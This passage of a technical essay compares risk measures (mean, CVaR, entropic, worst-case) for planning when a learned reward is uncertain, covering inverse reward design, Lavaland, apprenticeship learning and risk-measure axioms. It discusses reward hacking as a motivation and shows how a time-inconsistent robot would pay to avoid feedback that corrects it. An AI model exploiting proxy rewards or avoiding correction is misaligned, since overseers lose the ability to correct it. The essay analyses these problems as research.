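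### Why a Bayesian derivation gives the opposite sign

Hahami and colleagues also derive an effective reward from Bayesian inference, and there uncertainty raises it. They introduce a yes-or-no event, that an answer is "optimal", and assume its probability is exp(r/β) when the true reward is r. (They first shift the rewards so that the highest is zero.) Averaging over the uncertainty about r gives E[exp(r/β)]. Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, then yields the same policy as an effective reward of

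r̃(y) = +β · log E[exp(r(y)/β)]

This value is never below the mean. For a normal distribution it is μ + σ²/(2β), whereas the adversarial version gives μ − σ²/(2β). With the plus sign and θ = 0.001, crossing scores +11.1.

This optimism comes from the assumed exponential probability of success. Bayes' rule doesn't require optimism, since maximising the posterior mean is just as Bayesian. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about the wider family of methods that treat control as inference, calling them inherently risk-seeking because of how they define the likelihood. Supposing that an answer is optimal shifts belief towards hypotheses under which it is good, as if a helper had replaced the adversary. But a system's choice of an answer is not evidence that the true reward function favours it.

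Optimism can still be useful if the system will find out when it is wrong. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, gives an agent the exponential measure with the plus sign, so that it seeks out options it is unsure about. The agent's expected total shortfall against the best policy grows roughly with the square root of time, so its average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. Suppose the robot has 100 trips to make and a single crossing would reveal what the ground is worth. Crossing once and then always taking the better route is worth 3,074 on average, compared with −1,000 for always taking the detour. When developers train a language model against a fixed reward model, nothing corrects an overrated answer, so the minus sign is the right one.

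### Several objectives instead of several hypotheses

*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026), a paper from Apple, uses the same exponential formula to train language models on up to 17 known criteria at once, such as whether a medical answer is complete. Averaging the scores would let a high score on one criterion offset a failure on another, so the method combines them with this formula, which is approximately the mean minus a penalty for variance between the criteria. This problem differs from uncertainty about the reward because all the criteria count, so a low score on any of them is a real failure, whereas at most one of several rival reward hypotheses is true.

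With a 14-billion-parameter model, the exponential formula scored 0.254 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, compared with 0.207 for averaging. But asking a judge for one overall score reached 0.242, and using only the lowest criterion reached 0.243. The advantage was clearer at the end of training, when averaging had fallen to 0.042 and the exponential formula still scored 0.217. An explicit variance penalty ended at 0.153, though it did slightly better than the exponential formula with a 7-billion-parameter model. These results support using the formula to balance objectives, but they provide little evidence about whether it protects against a wrong reward.

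Montero and colleagues rescale the criteria to the same spread before combining them, because the raw scores come in different units. Uncertain rewards present the same problem.

### The choice depends on the units of reward

At θ = 0.001, crossing scores −3.2 and the detour −10, so the robot crosses. If every reward is doubled, crossing scores −28.5 and the detour −20, so the robot takes the detour. Doubling the rewards has the same effect on the choice as raising θ to 0.002 in the original units, where crossing scores −14.3 and the detour −10. For normal distributions, this happens because doubling the rewards doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Strzalecki's uniqueness theorem implies that doubling the rewards preserves the ranking only if θ is halved.

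If the stakes really have doubled, more caution may be reasonable. Suppose the robot has to make the trip twice over the same ground, so one unknown value applies to both trips. Its possible returns double, and it takes the detour. If it instead faces two patches with independent values, crossing both scores −6.4 against −20, so it crosses. O'Donoghue notes that only exponential utility (with the mean as a special case) always makes the scores of independent payoffs add.

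The scale of a learned reward is often only a convention. If Brown and colleagues had scaled their reward weights to length 2 instead of 1, every hypothesis would have ranked policies the same way, but a robot with a fixed θ would have become more cautious. The discount factor also matters, because raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the return from a constant reward by ten. A value of θ can therefore be interpreted only alongside the reward units and horizon it was chosen for.

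One remedy is to infer θ from a person's choices, as Strzalecki suggests for Ellsberg's urns. Someone who is indifferent between a certain 38 and a task worth either 100 or 0, without knowing which, has a θ of about 0.01 in those units. It also helps to make θ proportional to 1/β. Rewards then matter only through r/β, so doubling both the rewards and β leaves the policy unchanged.

A third remedy is to limit how far the adversary can move from the posterior, instead of penalizing it for moving. The score is the lowest mean return under any Q whose KL divergence from the posterior is at most η. With η = 0.0095, crossing scores −12.7. Doubling the rewards changes this to −25.4, against −20 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour either way. This version is a coherent risk measure, but it violates the sure-thing principle. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) explains that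 in any one problem, some size of penalty leads to the same choice as a given limit, though the two rules rank the other options differently.

The budget can also rule out an activity. In *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026), an investor with a large enough budget for doubt makes no trade, whereas one who uses a price always trades a little. Suppose the robot could cross any fraction of the ground for the same fraction of the payoff, or stay put and earn zero. With a price, it would always cross at least a little, because the variance penalty shrinks faster than the mean as the fraction gets smaller. With a budget of 0.0095, every fraction has a negative score, so it would stay put.

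## The case for planning against the worst plausible reward

The worst-case rule ranks policies by their lowest return across a chosen set of reward hypotheses. Crossing the uncertain ground can return −500 and the detour always returns −10, so the robot takes the detour. The probability of the −500 hypothesis does not affect this choice. If that probability were one in a million instead of 5%, and the other probabilities grew in proportion, the mean return from crossing would rise from +5 to about +32, but the worst-case score would still be −500.

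### Why probabilities might not count

Ignoring the probabilities over reward functions can be reasonable because they are sometimes close to arbitrary. If a feature never appeared in the evidence, its posterior comes from the prior. Two designers could then choose different priors with equally little justification and get different means and CVaRs for the same robot. They might agree more easily on which values are plausible.

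Optimisation also makes rare errors matter. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking by the existence of a state-action pair whose proxy reward greatly exceeds its true reward. One such pair may ruin a policy if the agent can reach it often, even if it is rare in ordinary behaviour. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, therefore treat the choice of policy as a zero-sum game in which the learner picks a policy and the environment picks the reward function under which that policy does worst.

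The second argument depends on the first, because searching over many policies doesn't bias a correct posterior mean. Even if the probabilities are wrong, the worst-case score is still a valid guarantee as long as the true reward function is in the set.

### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986; journal version 1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave this approach its standard basis in decision theory. They start from Ellsberg's urns. Someone who knows too little about the urn with the unknown mixture to form one prior might consider a set 𝒬 of priors and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. Suppose the set includes every share of black balls from 40% to 60%. A $100 bet on either colour is then worth $40 at worst, against $50 for the urn with the known, even mixture.

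Their theorem identifies the preferences that lead to this rule. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and an option that is at least as good as another in every state must rank at least as high. There are two further axioms:

- **Certainty-independence.** Mixing two options with the same third option leaves their ranking unchanged, provided the third option has the same result in every state. Ordinary independence drops this proviso.
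- **Uncertainty aversion.** A mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.

The weaker form of independence allows hedging to add value. A bet on black or a bet on red from the unknown urn is worth $40, but a fair coin toss between the two bets is worth $50 whatever the urn contains. Ordinary independence would require the toss to be worth $40 as well.

Gilboa and Schmeidler show in their proof that the resulting score has all four properties of a coherent risk measure. If each state is a reward hypothesis and utility is the policy's return, the axioms therefore permit the mean and CVaR as well as the worst-case rule. The set 𝒬 contains only the posterior for the mean, the reweightings that respect a cap for CVaR, and every distribution over the admitted hypotheses for the worst-case rule, including those that put all the weight on one hypothesis. The entropic measure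 violates certainty-independence, because mixing in a sure return shrinks the stakes and makes the measure less cautious. The theorem supports taking a minimum over a set but doesn't determine how large the set should be.

### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine worst-case planning with a way of finding plausible rewards. They treat the designer's proxy reward as evidence, on the assumption that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour that is good by the true reward in the environment they had in mind. The method has five steps:

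1. The designer writes a vector of proxy weights for features such as grass and dirt, with a training environment in mind.
2. The robot works out how it would behave in that environment if it followed the proxy, and records the expected feature counts φ̃.
3. For each candidate vector w of true weights, the robot calculates the probability that the designer would have written this proxy. It is exp(β w·φ̃)/Z(w), where a larger β means a more competent designer, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the proxies that the designer could have written.
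4. The robot multiplies this probability by the prior for w and rescales the results, which gives the reward posterior.
5. The robot samples weight vectors from the posterior and chooses the path with the best worst-case return over the sample.

Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One sums over a sample of proxies. The other uses a formula from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which in effect assumes that the robot has watched β demonstrations with feature counts φ̃.

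If the training environment contains no lava, the expected count for lava is zero under every proxy. The lava weight then drops out of both w·φ̃ and Z(w), so the designer's proxy is equally probable whether lava is harmless or disastrous. The proxy therefore gives the robot no evidence about lava's true reward, even if it assigns lava a definite value.

A planner can take the minimum over the sampled hypotheses once for the whole path or separately at each step. Suppose one hypothesis values a red cell at −1 and a blue cell at +1, and another reverses these values. A path through one cell of each colour is worth 0 under both hypotheses, but taking the minimum at each step gives −2. The stepwise version is equivalent to planning with a single reward function that assigns each cell its lowest sampled value. An ordinary planner can use that function, but the stepwise version doesn't capture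 the benefit of hedging.

Even so, the stepwise version was substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because they sampled a limited number of hypotheses. The stepwise version can use a different sampled hypothesis to capture the worst case for each terrain, whereas the whole-path version needs a single hypothesis that captures the worst case for every terrain.

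### The Lavaland experiments

Lavaland is a grid world in which a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared inverse reward design with a robot that followed the proxy literally, and recorded the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. There were four conditions:

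| Condition | What the robot observes | How the proxy can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | The designer never considered the weight on lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that always agree in training | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | Fifty numbers per cell, with a distribution that depends on the terrain | A linear reward fitted to 1,000 samples of safe terrain gives lava an arbitrary value |
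| Classifier features | The output of a classifier for grass, dirt and target | The classifier may label lava as the target |

In the last two conditions, the designer's intended values were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in the first two conditions. Results were similar in the third condition, which used raw observations. This is impressive because the robot had no feature that identified lava. All the methods did much worse with classifier features. At least one lava cell on the map often looked like the target to the literal robot. The classifier had already forced the terrain into three categories, which made the uncertainty about lava harder for inverse reward design to recover.

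These experiments are better evidence for treating the proxy as uncertain than for the worst-case rule. No robot maximised the posterior mean or CVaR, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the posterior from the effect of the risk measure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose their planner after trying alternatives on the first two conditions. A robot that never moved would have had a perfect score, because the measure counted only contact with lava.

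They also acknowledge that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava, because both are absent from training and the worst plausible value of each is bad.

### Matching a demonstrator too closely

A demonstrator can provide a standard for the worst case. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, assume that the true reward is a weighted average of k known reward functions r₁, …, r_k, with unknown weights that are never negative. Their method, LPAL, looks for the policy π with the largest guaranteed margin over the demonstrator's policy π_E:

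max over π of min over i of [ v(π, rᵢ) − v(π_E, rᵢ) ]

The margin under any weighted average of the k functions is the same weighted average of their margins, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. The planner therefore needs to check only the k functions themselves. It does this with a linear program that maximises a number B over the polytope of achievable occupancies, with B no larger than any of the k margins. Copying the demonstrator gives a margin of zero, so the best policy does at least as well as the demonstrator under every admitted reward, apart from errors in estimating the demonstrator's returns.

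This works well when the designer knows which features are good and which are bad. In a driving simulator, Syed and Schapire used an earlier algorithm with the same objective to learn from a driver who went slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The demonstrator collided 2.23 times per second, while the learned policy drove at medium speed with no collisions and no time off the road. The algorithm found an equally good policy without a demonstrator by maximising the worst-case return itself.

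If the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, the set has to include both the feature and its negative. Suppose a policy's count for the feature exceeds the demonstrator's by d. The two margins are then d and −d, and the smaller is −|d|. Any difference from the demonstrator counts as a loss, so the best achievable margin is zero, and only a policy that matches every feature count exactly can reach it. LPAL moved so randomly in Brown and colleagues' grid of red and white cells because its objective was to reproduce the demonstration's feature counts.

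LPAL can also stay too close to a poor demonstrator when the signs are known. Syed and colleagues created three drivers, each perfect on one feature and mediocre on the other two. They then averaged the value of each policy over 10,000 random sets of weights:

| Demonstrator | Demonstrator's value | LPAL | Earlier algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoids cars | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
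| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

No policy can beat the fast driver on speed, so the smallest margin can't exceed zero. A policy that matches the driver's speed and avoids every collision therefore scores no higher than one that matches the speed and crashes as often as the driver does. Syed and colleagues describe this as a failure to break ties well. The earlier algorithm has the same formal guarantee, so its better results don't follow from the worst-case objective.

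### Which hypotheses belong in the set

This rule ignores how probable each hypothesis in the set is, so the choice of policy depends on which hypotheses the set includes. Suppose someone suggests a hypothesis with a one-in-a-million probability, under which the detour is worth −501 and crossing is worth 50. If the robot adds it to the set, the worst case for the detour becomes −501, against −500 for crossing. The robot then crosses, even though the hypothesis under which crossing is worth −500 has a 5% probability.

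A wide set of plausible rewards can also keep the robot from trying anything new. If an unfamiliar feature could be worth anything from −M to +M per visit, each expected visit lowers the worst-case score by M. The robot will use the feature only if doing so gains more than M per visit elsewhere, and if M has no limit it never will. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, saw a mild form of this in a 12-by-12 grid. A robot that assumed the worst of 100 sampled rewards in each cell preferred to stay near its starting point, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". This may not last if the robot can ask questions, because the answers narrow the posterior and the sampled rewards come to agree.

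Using samples also makes the worst case depend on probabilities again. A sample of ten reward functions has a 40% chance of including the −500 hypothesis, and a sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance. If the hypothesis had a probability of one in a million, a sample of 100 would almost always omit it. The sample size therefore implicitly sets the level of caution.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead defines the set as all reward functions sufficiently correlated with the proxy, and plans against the worst of them. The weights of that worst reward function show a designer which features are most open to exploitation. In one case, these included headway, the gap between vehicles. Defining the set this way requires no prior, but the designer still has to decide how much correlation is enough.

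### Shrinking the set by probability

An obvious way to deal with far-fetched hypotheses is to exclude the least probable ones. A planner could remove a fixed share of the posterior, choosing for each policy the hypotheses under which it does worst. The worst remaining return is the policy's VaR at a tail level equal to the share removed. The robot takes the detour if the planner removes 5% and crosses if it removes 10%, and in both cases the planner ignores how bad the removed hypotheses are. If the planner instead keeps the same set of hypotheses for every policy, chosen in advance, that set is a confidence region, and planning against its worst case tends to be more cautious than the stated confidence requires.

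The alternative is to keep every hypothesis but limit how much each can be reweighted, which gives CVaR. Under CVaR, the robot takes the detour whether the tail level is 5% or 10%.

A designer who uses probabilities to shrink the set still relies on the posterior, though perhaps less heavily, because deciding whether a hypothesis is plausible enough to include is easier than saying whether its probability is 2% or 4%. Even the worst-case rule has a tail level when the list of hypotheses is finite. For N equally weighted reward functions, it equals CVaR at a tail level of 1/N, so developers who score a language model's answer by the lowest of five reward models are using CVaR at the worst 20%.

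## Which axioms should bind when the risk lies in the reward

Every risk measure considered so far, except the mean, violates at least one axiom proposed for measuring risk. Most of these axioms come from finance. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed the four conditions that define a coherent measure and used them to examine quantile-based methods and the margin rules of exchanges and securities regulators.

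*Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) describes how a supervisor might arrive at such a measure. The supervisor first decides which financial positions are acceptable. A position's score is then the most capital its owner could take out while leaving it acceptable. If a position is worth 10 more in every circumstance, the owner can take out 10 more, so translation invariance follows.

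Majumdar and Pavone apply this reasoning to robots, using the six axioms that together allow only mixtures of CVaRs. But before stating the axioms, they assume that the costs are sums of money.

Learned rewards differ from money. A robot's owner can set aside £500 to cover a repair, but can't set aside 500 units of reward to make up for the robot pursuing the wrong goal. The units are often arbitrary too, and we may never observe the true reward. Each axiom therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on money.

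| Axiom | Mean | VaR | CVaR and other spectral measures | Entropic | Worst case | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Translation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Positive homogeneity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Subadditivity | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Concavity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
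| Comonotone additivity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Law invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time consistency | Yes | No | No | For news about the reward | Weak form only | No |

The table differs from Majumdar and Pavone's in one entry. They list only law invariance for the mean-variance rule, but adding a constant to every return leaves the variance unchanged, so the rule also satisfies translation invariance.

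The entropic measure is concave (convex in Majumdar and Pavone's cost convention), even though it is neither positively homogeneous nor subadditive. It isn't subadditive because doubling a risk can more than double the penalty, as it does for crossing the uncertain ground.

### Better under every hypothesis

If policy A returns at least 2 more than policy B under every hypothesis, monotonicity and translation invariance together require A to score at least 2 higher, though neither axiom does alone. By monotonicity, A scores at least as high as B plus a sure gain of 2, and that gain adds 2 to B's score by translation invariance.

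Monotonicity is the hardest axiom to reject, because if policy A beats policy B under every hypothesis, the person is better off with A whichever hypothesis is true. This argument doesn't depend on the hypotheses' probabilities, and it still holds if the rewards under any single hypothesis are shifted or rescaled. But monotonicity rarely settles a choice. Crossing the uncertain ground beats the detour under three of the five hypotheses and loses under the other two, so monotonicity doesn't rank them. It also doesn't protect against an error that all the hypotheses share. If every member of a reward-model ensemble overrates long answers, a padded answer may beat a concise one under every hypothesis.

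Translation invariance can be justified without referring to deposits. If a designer adds a constant b to the reward at every step, every policy's return rises by b/(1 − γ) under every hypothesis. The increase doesn't change which policy is best for the person, so it shouldn't change the robot's choice.

The axiom also simplifies computation. Queeney and Benosman use it with positive homogeneity to write ρ(r + γV) as r + γρ(V), where r is the reward now and V is the uncertain value of what follows. They can then apply the risk measure to the targets that an ordinary learning algorithm already computes. This works because their rewards are known and only the transitions are uncertain. If r also varies across hypotheses, r can't be moved outside ρ.

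### Hedging between hypotheses

A blend of two policies earns the average of their returns under each hypothesis, so concavity means that hedging between hypotheses never lowers a robot's score below the average of the two policies' scores. Suppose each of two policies loses 100 under a different hypothesis, each with a 4% probability, and returns 0 otherwise. A half-and-half blend loses 50 if either hypothesis is true, which has a total probability of 8%.

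| Measure | Either policy alone | Half-and-half blend |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −4 | −4 |
| VaR at the worst 5% | 0 | −50 |
| CVaR at the worst 5% | −80 | −50 |
| Entropic, θ = 0.01 | −6.6 | −5.1 |
| Worst case | −100 | −50 |

VaR excludes a loss that has a 4% chance of occurring but not one that has an 8% chance, so choosing policies by VaR favours concentrating the harm in a single hypothesis. This suits pass-or-fail goals. For example, an owner who regards any loss above 40 as failure has a 96% chance of success with either policy alone but only 92% with the blend. However, few learned rewards describe pass-or-fail goals.

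A more general objection applies when the robot blends the policies by tossing a coin once. Its probability of losing 100 is then half of 8%, or 4%, the same as if it had picked either policy outright. A person who cares only about the outcome of a single run has no reason to value the toss. The toss improves the CVaR and entropic scores only because the calculation averages over chance before accounting for the different reward hypotheses.

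The hedge is more substantial if a thousand robots each toss their own coin. The risk is then an 8% chance that about half of them lose 100, instead of a 4% chance that all of them do. The hedge is also real if a single robot divides its time between the policies, because every run then contains some of each. Concavity is most convincing in these two cases.

Subadditivity is harder to interpret because it involves the sum of two returns. One robot can't carry out two policies at once, so the sum must refer to two robots, or to two separate tasks, whose value depends on the same unknown reward function. Majumdar and Pavone raise a similar doubt about a humanoid robot that is penalised for leaning and for looking away from a target. The robot can't control its torso and gaze independently, so it is unclear what diversifying between them would mean. They ask whether subadditivity and comonotone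 additivity should be dropped for such tasks. Many learned rewards have this structure. For example, a cleaning robot's tidying and its breakages result from the same movements. Concavity avoids the difficulty because a blend of two policies is always another policy.

### When stakes double or losses coincide

Majumdar and Pavone defend positive homogeneity on the grounds that scaling is a change of units, like converting pounds to pence. For learned rewards, the axiom lets a designer multiply every reward hypothesis by the same factor without changing the robot's choice, which is useful when the scale is arbitrary.

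But positive homogeneity also applies when the stakes really double, and the owner may then want the extra caution that the entropic measure provides. A designer who uses that measure must know whether larger numbers mean higher stakes or only a different scale. With a learned reward, this is often unclear, which is the best practical argument for the axiom.

Comonotone additivity concerns returns that rise and fall together. Suppose a household has two robots, each with a 4% probability of losing 100, and the household's total loss is the sum of the two.

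| Measure | Sum of the separate scores | Both lose under the same hypothesis | They lose under different hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at the worst 5% | −160 | −160 | −100 |
| Entropic, θ = 0.01 | −13.3 | −22.8 | −12.9 |

Both measures favor diversification. When the losses coincide, CVaR adds the two scores, as comonotone additivity requires, whereas the entropic measure gives a score much lower than the sum. Someone who thinks that simultaneous failures make each other worse, perhaps because a working robot could have cleaned up after a failed one, has good reason to prefer the entropic score.

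Comonotone additivity is useful mainly because it narrows the choice. The other five axioms alone also allow more complicated measures than mixtures of CVaRs, such as the lowest score from several mixtures. The standard semi-deviation in Majumdar and Pavone's table, which penalises shortfalls below the mean, satisfies all their axioms except this one. Convenience is a weak reason to accept the axiom, and reward uncertainty provides no compelling one.

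### Equal distributions from unequal evidence

Majumdar and Pavone defend law invariance with an example of two policies and two equally likely hypotheses. One policy costs 1 under the first hypothesis and 10 under the second, while the other costs 10 under the first and 1 under the second. They argue that the two policies are equally risky. The axiom lets a planner compute a policy's score from a sorted list of returns without recording which hypothesis produced each one.

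The probabilities in a reward posterior can differ greatly in how much evidence supports them. Suppose one policy loses 100 if people dislike long answers, and a thousand comparisons support a 5% probability that they do. Another loses 100 if an unfamiliar material is dangerous, and its 5% probability comes entirely from the prior. If neither policy loses anything otherwise, law invariance requires the same score for both, because their loss distributions are the same. People who prefer to bet on Ellsberg's urn with the known mixture would disagree, since they treat a known 50% differently from a guessed 50%.

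Wang (2024) proposes a compromise, partial law invariance, which applies law invariance only to events whose probabilities are free of model uncertainty. Wang characterises the coherent measures that satisfy this weaker condition and constructs versions of CVaR and the entropic measure that satisfy it. A designer could use such a measure to take well-supported probabilities at face value and be more cautious about the rest, but would have to decide which probabilities are well supported.

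The timing of information gives another reason to doubt law invariance. In an example from Artzner and colleagues, two positions each return −5 in two of eight equally likely states and 13 in the other six, so each has a CVaR of 1 at the worst 37.5%. We then learn which half of the states contains the true one. In the first position, both bad states are in the same half, so the CVaR becomes either −5 or 13. In the second, there is one bad state in each half, so the CVaR stays at 1 either way. A supervisor who will review the position at that point might well prefer the second, although the two distributions were identical at the start.

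### When feedback arrives before the final choice

Time consistency matters if a robot receives feedback about the reward and can then choose again. Suppose there are eight equally likely reward hypotheses, and its owner will soon reveal which half contains the true one. A policy returns −10, 12, 12 and 12 under the four hypotheses in the first half, and 1 under all four in the second. The robot can also do nothing, which returns 0.

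| When the robot evaluates the policy | CVaR at the worst 50% | Entropic, θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message | −1.75 | 0.997 |
| After learning that the first half is right | 1 | 0.993 |
| After learning that the second half is right | 1 | 1 |

Before the message, the worst four returns are −10, 1, 1 and 1, so the policy's CVaR is −1.75 and the robot prefers to do nothing, which scores 0. After either message, the policy's CVaR is 1 and the robot prefers to follow the policy. The robot can predict this change, so it would give up almost 1.75 units of return to avoid hearing the message. The cleaning robot with the magazines avoided a free answer for a similar reason.

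This can also happen at the small tail levels used in practice. Artzner and colleagues describe a position whose CVaR over the worst 1% of outcomes is 0.625 at first but rises to 1 after either of two pieces of news.

CVaR's limit on reweighting explains the reversal. At the worst 50%, an adversary can at most double the probability of any hypothesis. Before the message, the adversary raises the −10 hypothesis from 1/8 to 1/4 and puts the remaining 3/4 on hypotheses worth 1, leaving nothing on those worth 12. If these weights were conditioned on the first half being right, all the weight would be on −10. But if the robot recalculates CVaR after learning that the first half is right, the −10 hypothesis starts at 1/4, and the adversary can raise it only to 1/2.

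Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2007) state the general condition in *Coherent multiperiod risk adjusted values and Bellman's principle*: a coherent measure is time consistent exactly when the set of distributions over which it takes the lowest mean is "stable". A set is stable if it contains every distribution formed by taking the message probabilities from one member and the probabilities conditional on each message from others.

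The 2002 paper shows how CVaR fails this test. With four equally likely states and a tail level of 75%, CVaR permits only distributions that give each state a probability of at most 1/3. One permitted distribution gives the first state no weight, and another gives the fourth state none. News then reveals whether the true state is one of the first two or one of the last two. If it is one of the first two, the first distribution makes the second state certain, and if it is one of the last two, the second distribution makes the third state certain. When the two messages are equally likely, combining these updated distributions gives the second and third states a probability of 1/2 each, which exceeds the limit.

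The entropic measure avoids the reversal because its exponential average can be taken in stages. If the messages are equally likely and the scores after them are ρ₁ and ρ₂, the score beforehand satisfies

exp(−θρ) = ½ exp(−θρ₁) + ½ exp(−θρ₂)

The earlier score therefore lies between the two later ones. If one policy scores higher than another after every message, it also scores higher before the message.

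### The theorem that singles out the entropic measure

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009) prove in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* that only the entropic family, including its two limits, the mean and the worst case, meets six requirements. These are monotonicity, translation invariance, a score of zero for a return of zero, law invariance, time consistency and relevance, which means that a loss with any positive probability must lower the score. The theorem also allows negative values of θ, which favour risk, but requiring concavity excludes them.

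The proof starts with a fair coin toss that either adds or subtracts a small amount. The measure determines how much compensation this toss requires, and the entropic measure gives the same amount for exactly one value of θ. Law invariance ensures that every later toss requires the same compensation, and time consistency lets us add up the compensation over a series of tosses. A suitable rule for when to stop tossing can approximate any bounded distribution of returns as closely as desired, so the measure must agree with the entropic measure on all of them. The theorem assumes that new randomness can always arrive, so it doesn't strictly apply to a robot that will receive one yes-or-no answer.

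Kupper and Schachermayer also prove a version without translation invariance. Under slightly different technical conditions, the measure must then be u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) for some increasing function u, which ranks policies by expected utility. A designer who wants time consistency and law invariance must therefore use expected utility, the theory behind the case for the mean, although u may be curved.

Within the entropic family, only the mean and the worst case satisfy positive homogeneity. A designer who wants an intermediate level of caution, and accepts the other conditions, must therefore choose between time consistency and a measure that is unaffected by the scale of the reward. This is the main difference between the entropic measure, which is time consistent, and CVaR, which is unaffected by scale. Time consistency seems more important if the robot will learn about the reward while it acts,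 because without it the robot may avoid feedback that would correct its mistakes. This argument does not apply if the robot will learn nothing more.

The worst-case rule passes only a weak form of the test. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, prove that under mild conditions at least one of its optimal plans is time consistent, but others may not be. Suppose one message would leave the robot with a return of −500 whatever it did. The worst case is then −500 for every plan, so an optimal plan may be wasteful after the other message. If that message arrives, the robot will want to change such a plan.

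The entropic measure's consistency also has limits. In the earlier example, a coin toss between two policies scored −5.1 at θ = 0.01, but either policy alone scored −6.6. A robot would therefore choose the toss over a certain return of −6, then prefer the −6 once the coin landed. The measure is consistent when the robot learns about the reward but not when it learns the outcome of a chance event, because the calculation averages over chance first. Applying the same θ to chance would remove this inconsistency, but it would make the robot as averse to chance as it is to uncertainty about the reward.

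Discounting can cause another reversal. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, note that applying the entropic measure to the total discounted return may produce inconsistent policies. A plan made at the start multiplies returns that begin t steps later by γᵗ, which affects choices among them just as multiplying θ by γᵗ would. With γ = 0.9, a robot plans its choices ten steps ahead using about 35% of its full θ. If it recalculates with the full θ when it gets there, it will be more cautious than it planned.

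### Dynamic programming for CVaR

Dynamic programming finds a good policy by working backwards, using the value of each later state to choose the action before it. CVaR's inconsistency rules out the simplest form of this method. One solution is to apply CVaR separately at each step, to the scores from the next step. Majumdar and Pavone recommend such nested measures for sequential decisions, and Shapiro and Pichler compare them to the total cost of buying insurance one period at a time.

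Nested CVaR is time consistent, but its score depends on how information arrives, even when the policy and the posterior stay the same. For the policy with eight hypotheses, the score at the worst 50% is −1.75 if the robot learns the true hypothesis all at once. The score is 1 if the robot first learns which half of the list contains the true hypothesis and then learns which one it is. If three yes-or-no messages each halve the list, CVaR takes the worse branch at every step and the score is −10. Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge that nested measures are harder to interpret, and these differences would be difficult to explain to an owner.

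Step-by-step caution can also require a lot of data. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, find that the number of samples needed for nested CVaR grows with the inverse square of the tail level. Moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% takes about 100 times as many samples. For the nested entropic measure, their other paper proves that a factor of exp(θ/(1 − γ)) is unavoidable in the worst case, with rewards between 0 and 1. At θ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this factor is about 22,000. No finite number of samples is enough for the worst-case rule, since the data may always be missing a rare transition. These results concern unknown transitions, not unknown rewards, but a robot learning both would face the same data requirements.

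The alternative is to keep the CVaR of the total return and have the robot remember more. Once the threshold σ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula is fixed, maximising CVaR means minimising the average amount by which the return falls below σ. Because this is an ordinary average, dynamic programming works if the robot tracks how far its return so far is from σ.

With σ = 1 in the eight-hypothesis example, following the policy after the first message has an expected shortfall of 2.75, while doing nothing has a shortfall of 1. After the second message, the policy has no shortfall. The robot therefore does nothing after the first message and follows the policy after the second. It keeps to this plan even though recalculating CVaR after the first message would favour the policy.

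The standard version of this method is hard to use for learning because the robot receives a signal only at the end of a run. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) instead reward each step by how much it reduces the remaining shortfall. They prove that repeated updates converge to the correct values from any bounded starting point, which wasn't true of the earlier version. Their algorithms round the extra variable to a grid, with a bound on the resulting error, and find policies for every tail level in a single run.

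Another popular method tracks the current tail level instead of the shortfall. Researchers already knew that it returns the wrong policy in some cases, and Godbout and Durand (2025) explain why in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. The method chooses a worst-case reweighting separately at each step, and these choices may not combine into a single reweighting of complete histories, so it can overestimate a policy's CVaR. They also construct a problem in which no single policy based on the state and the current tail level is optimal for every starting tail level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each starting level.

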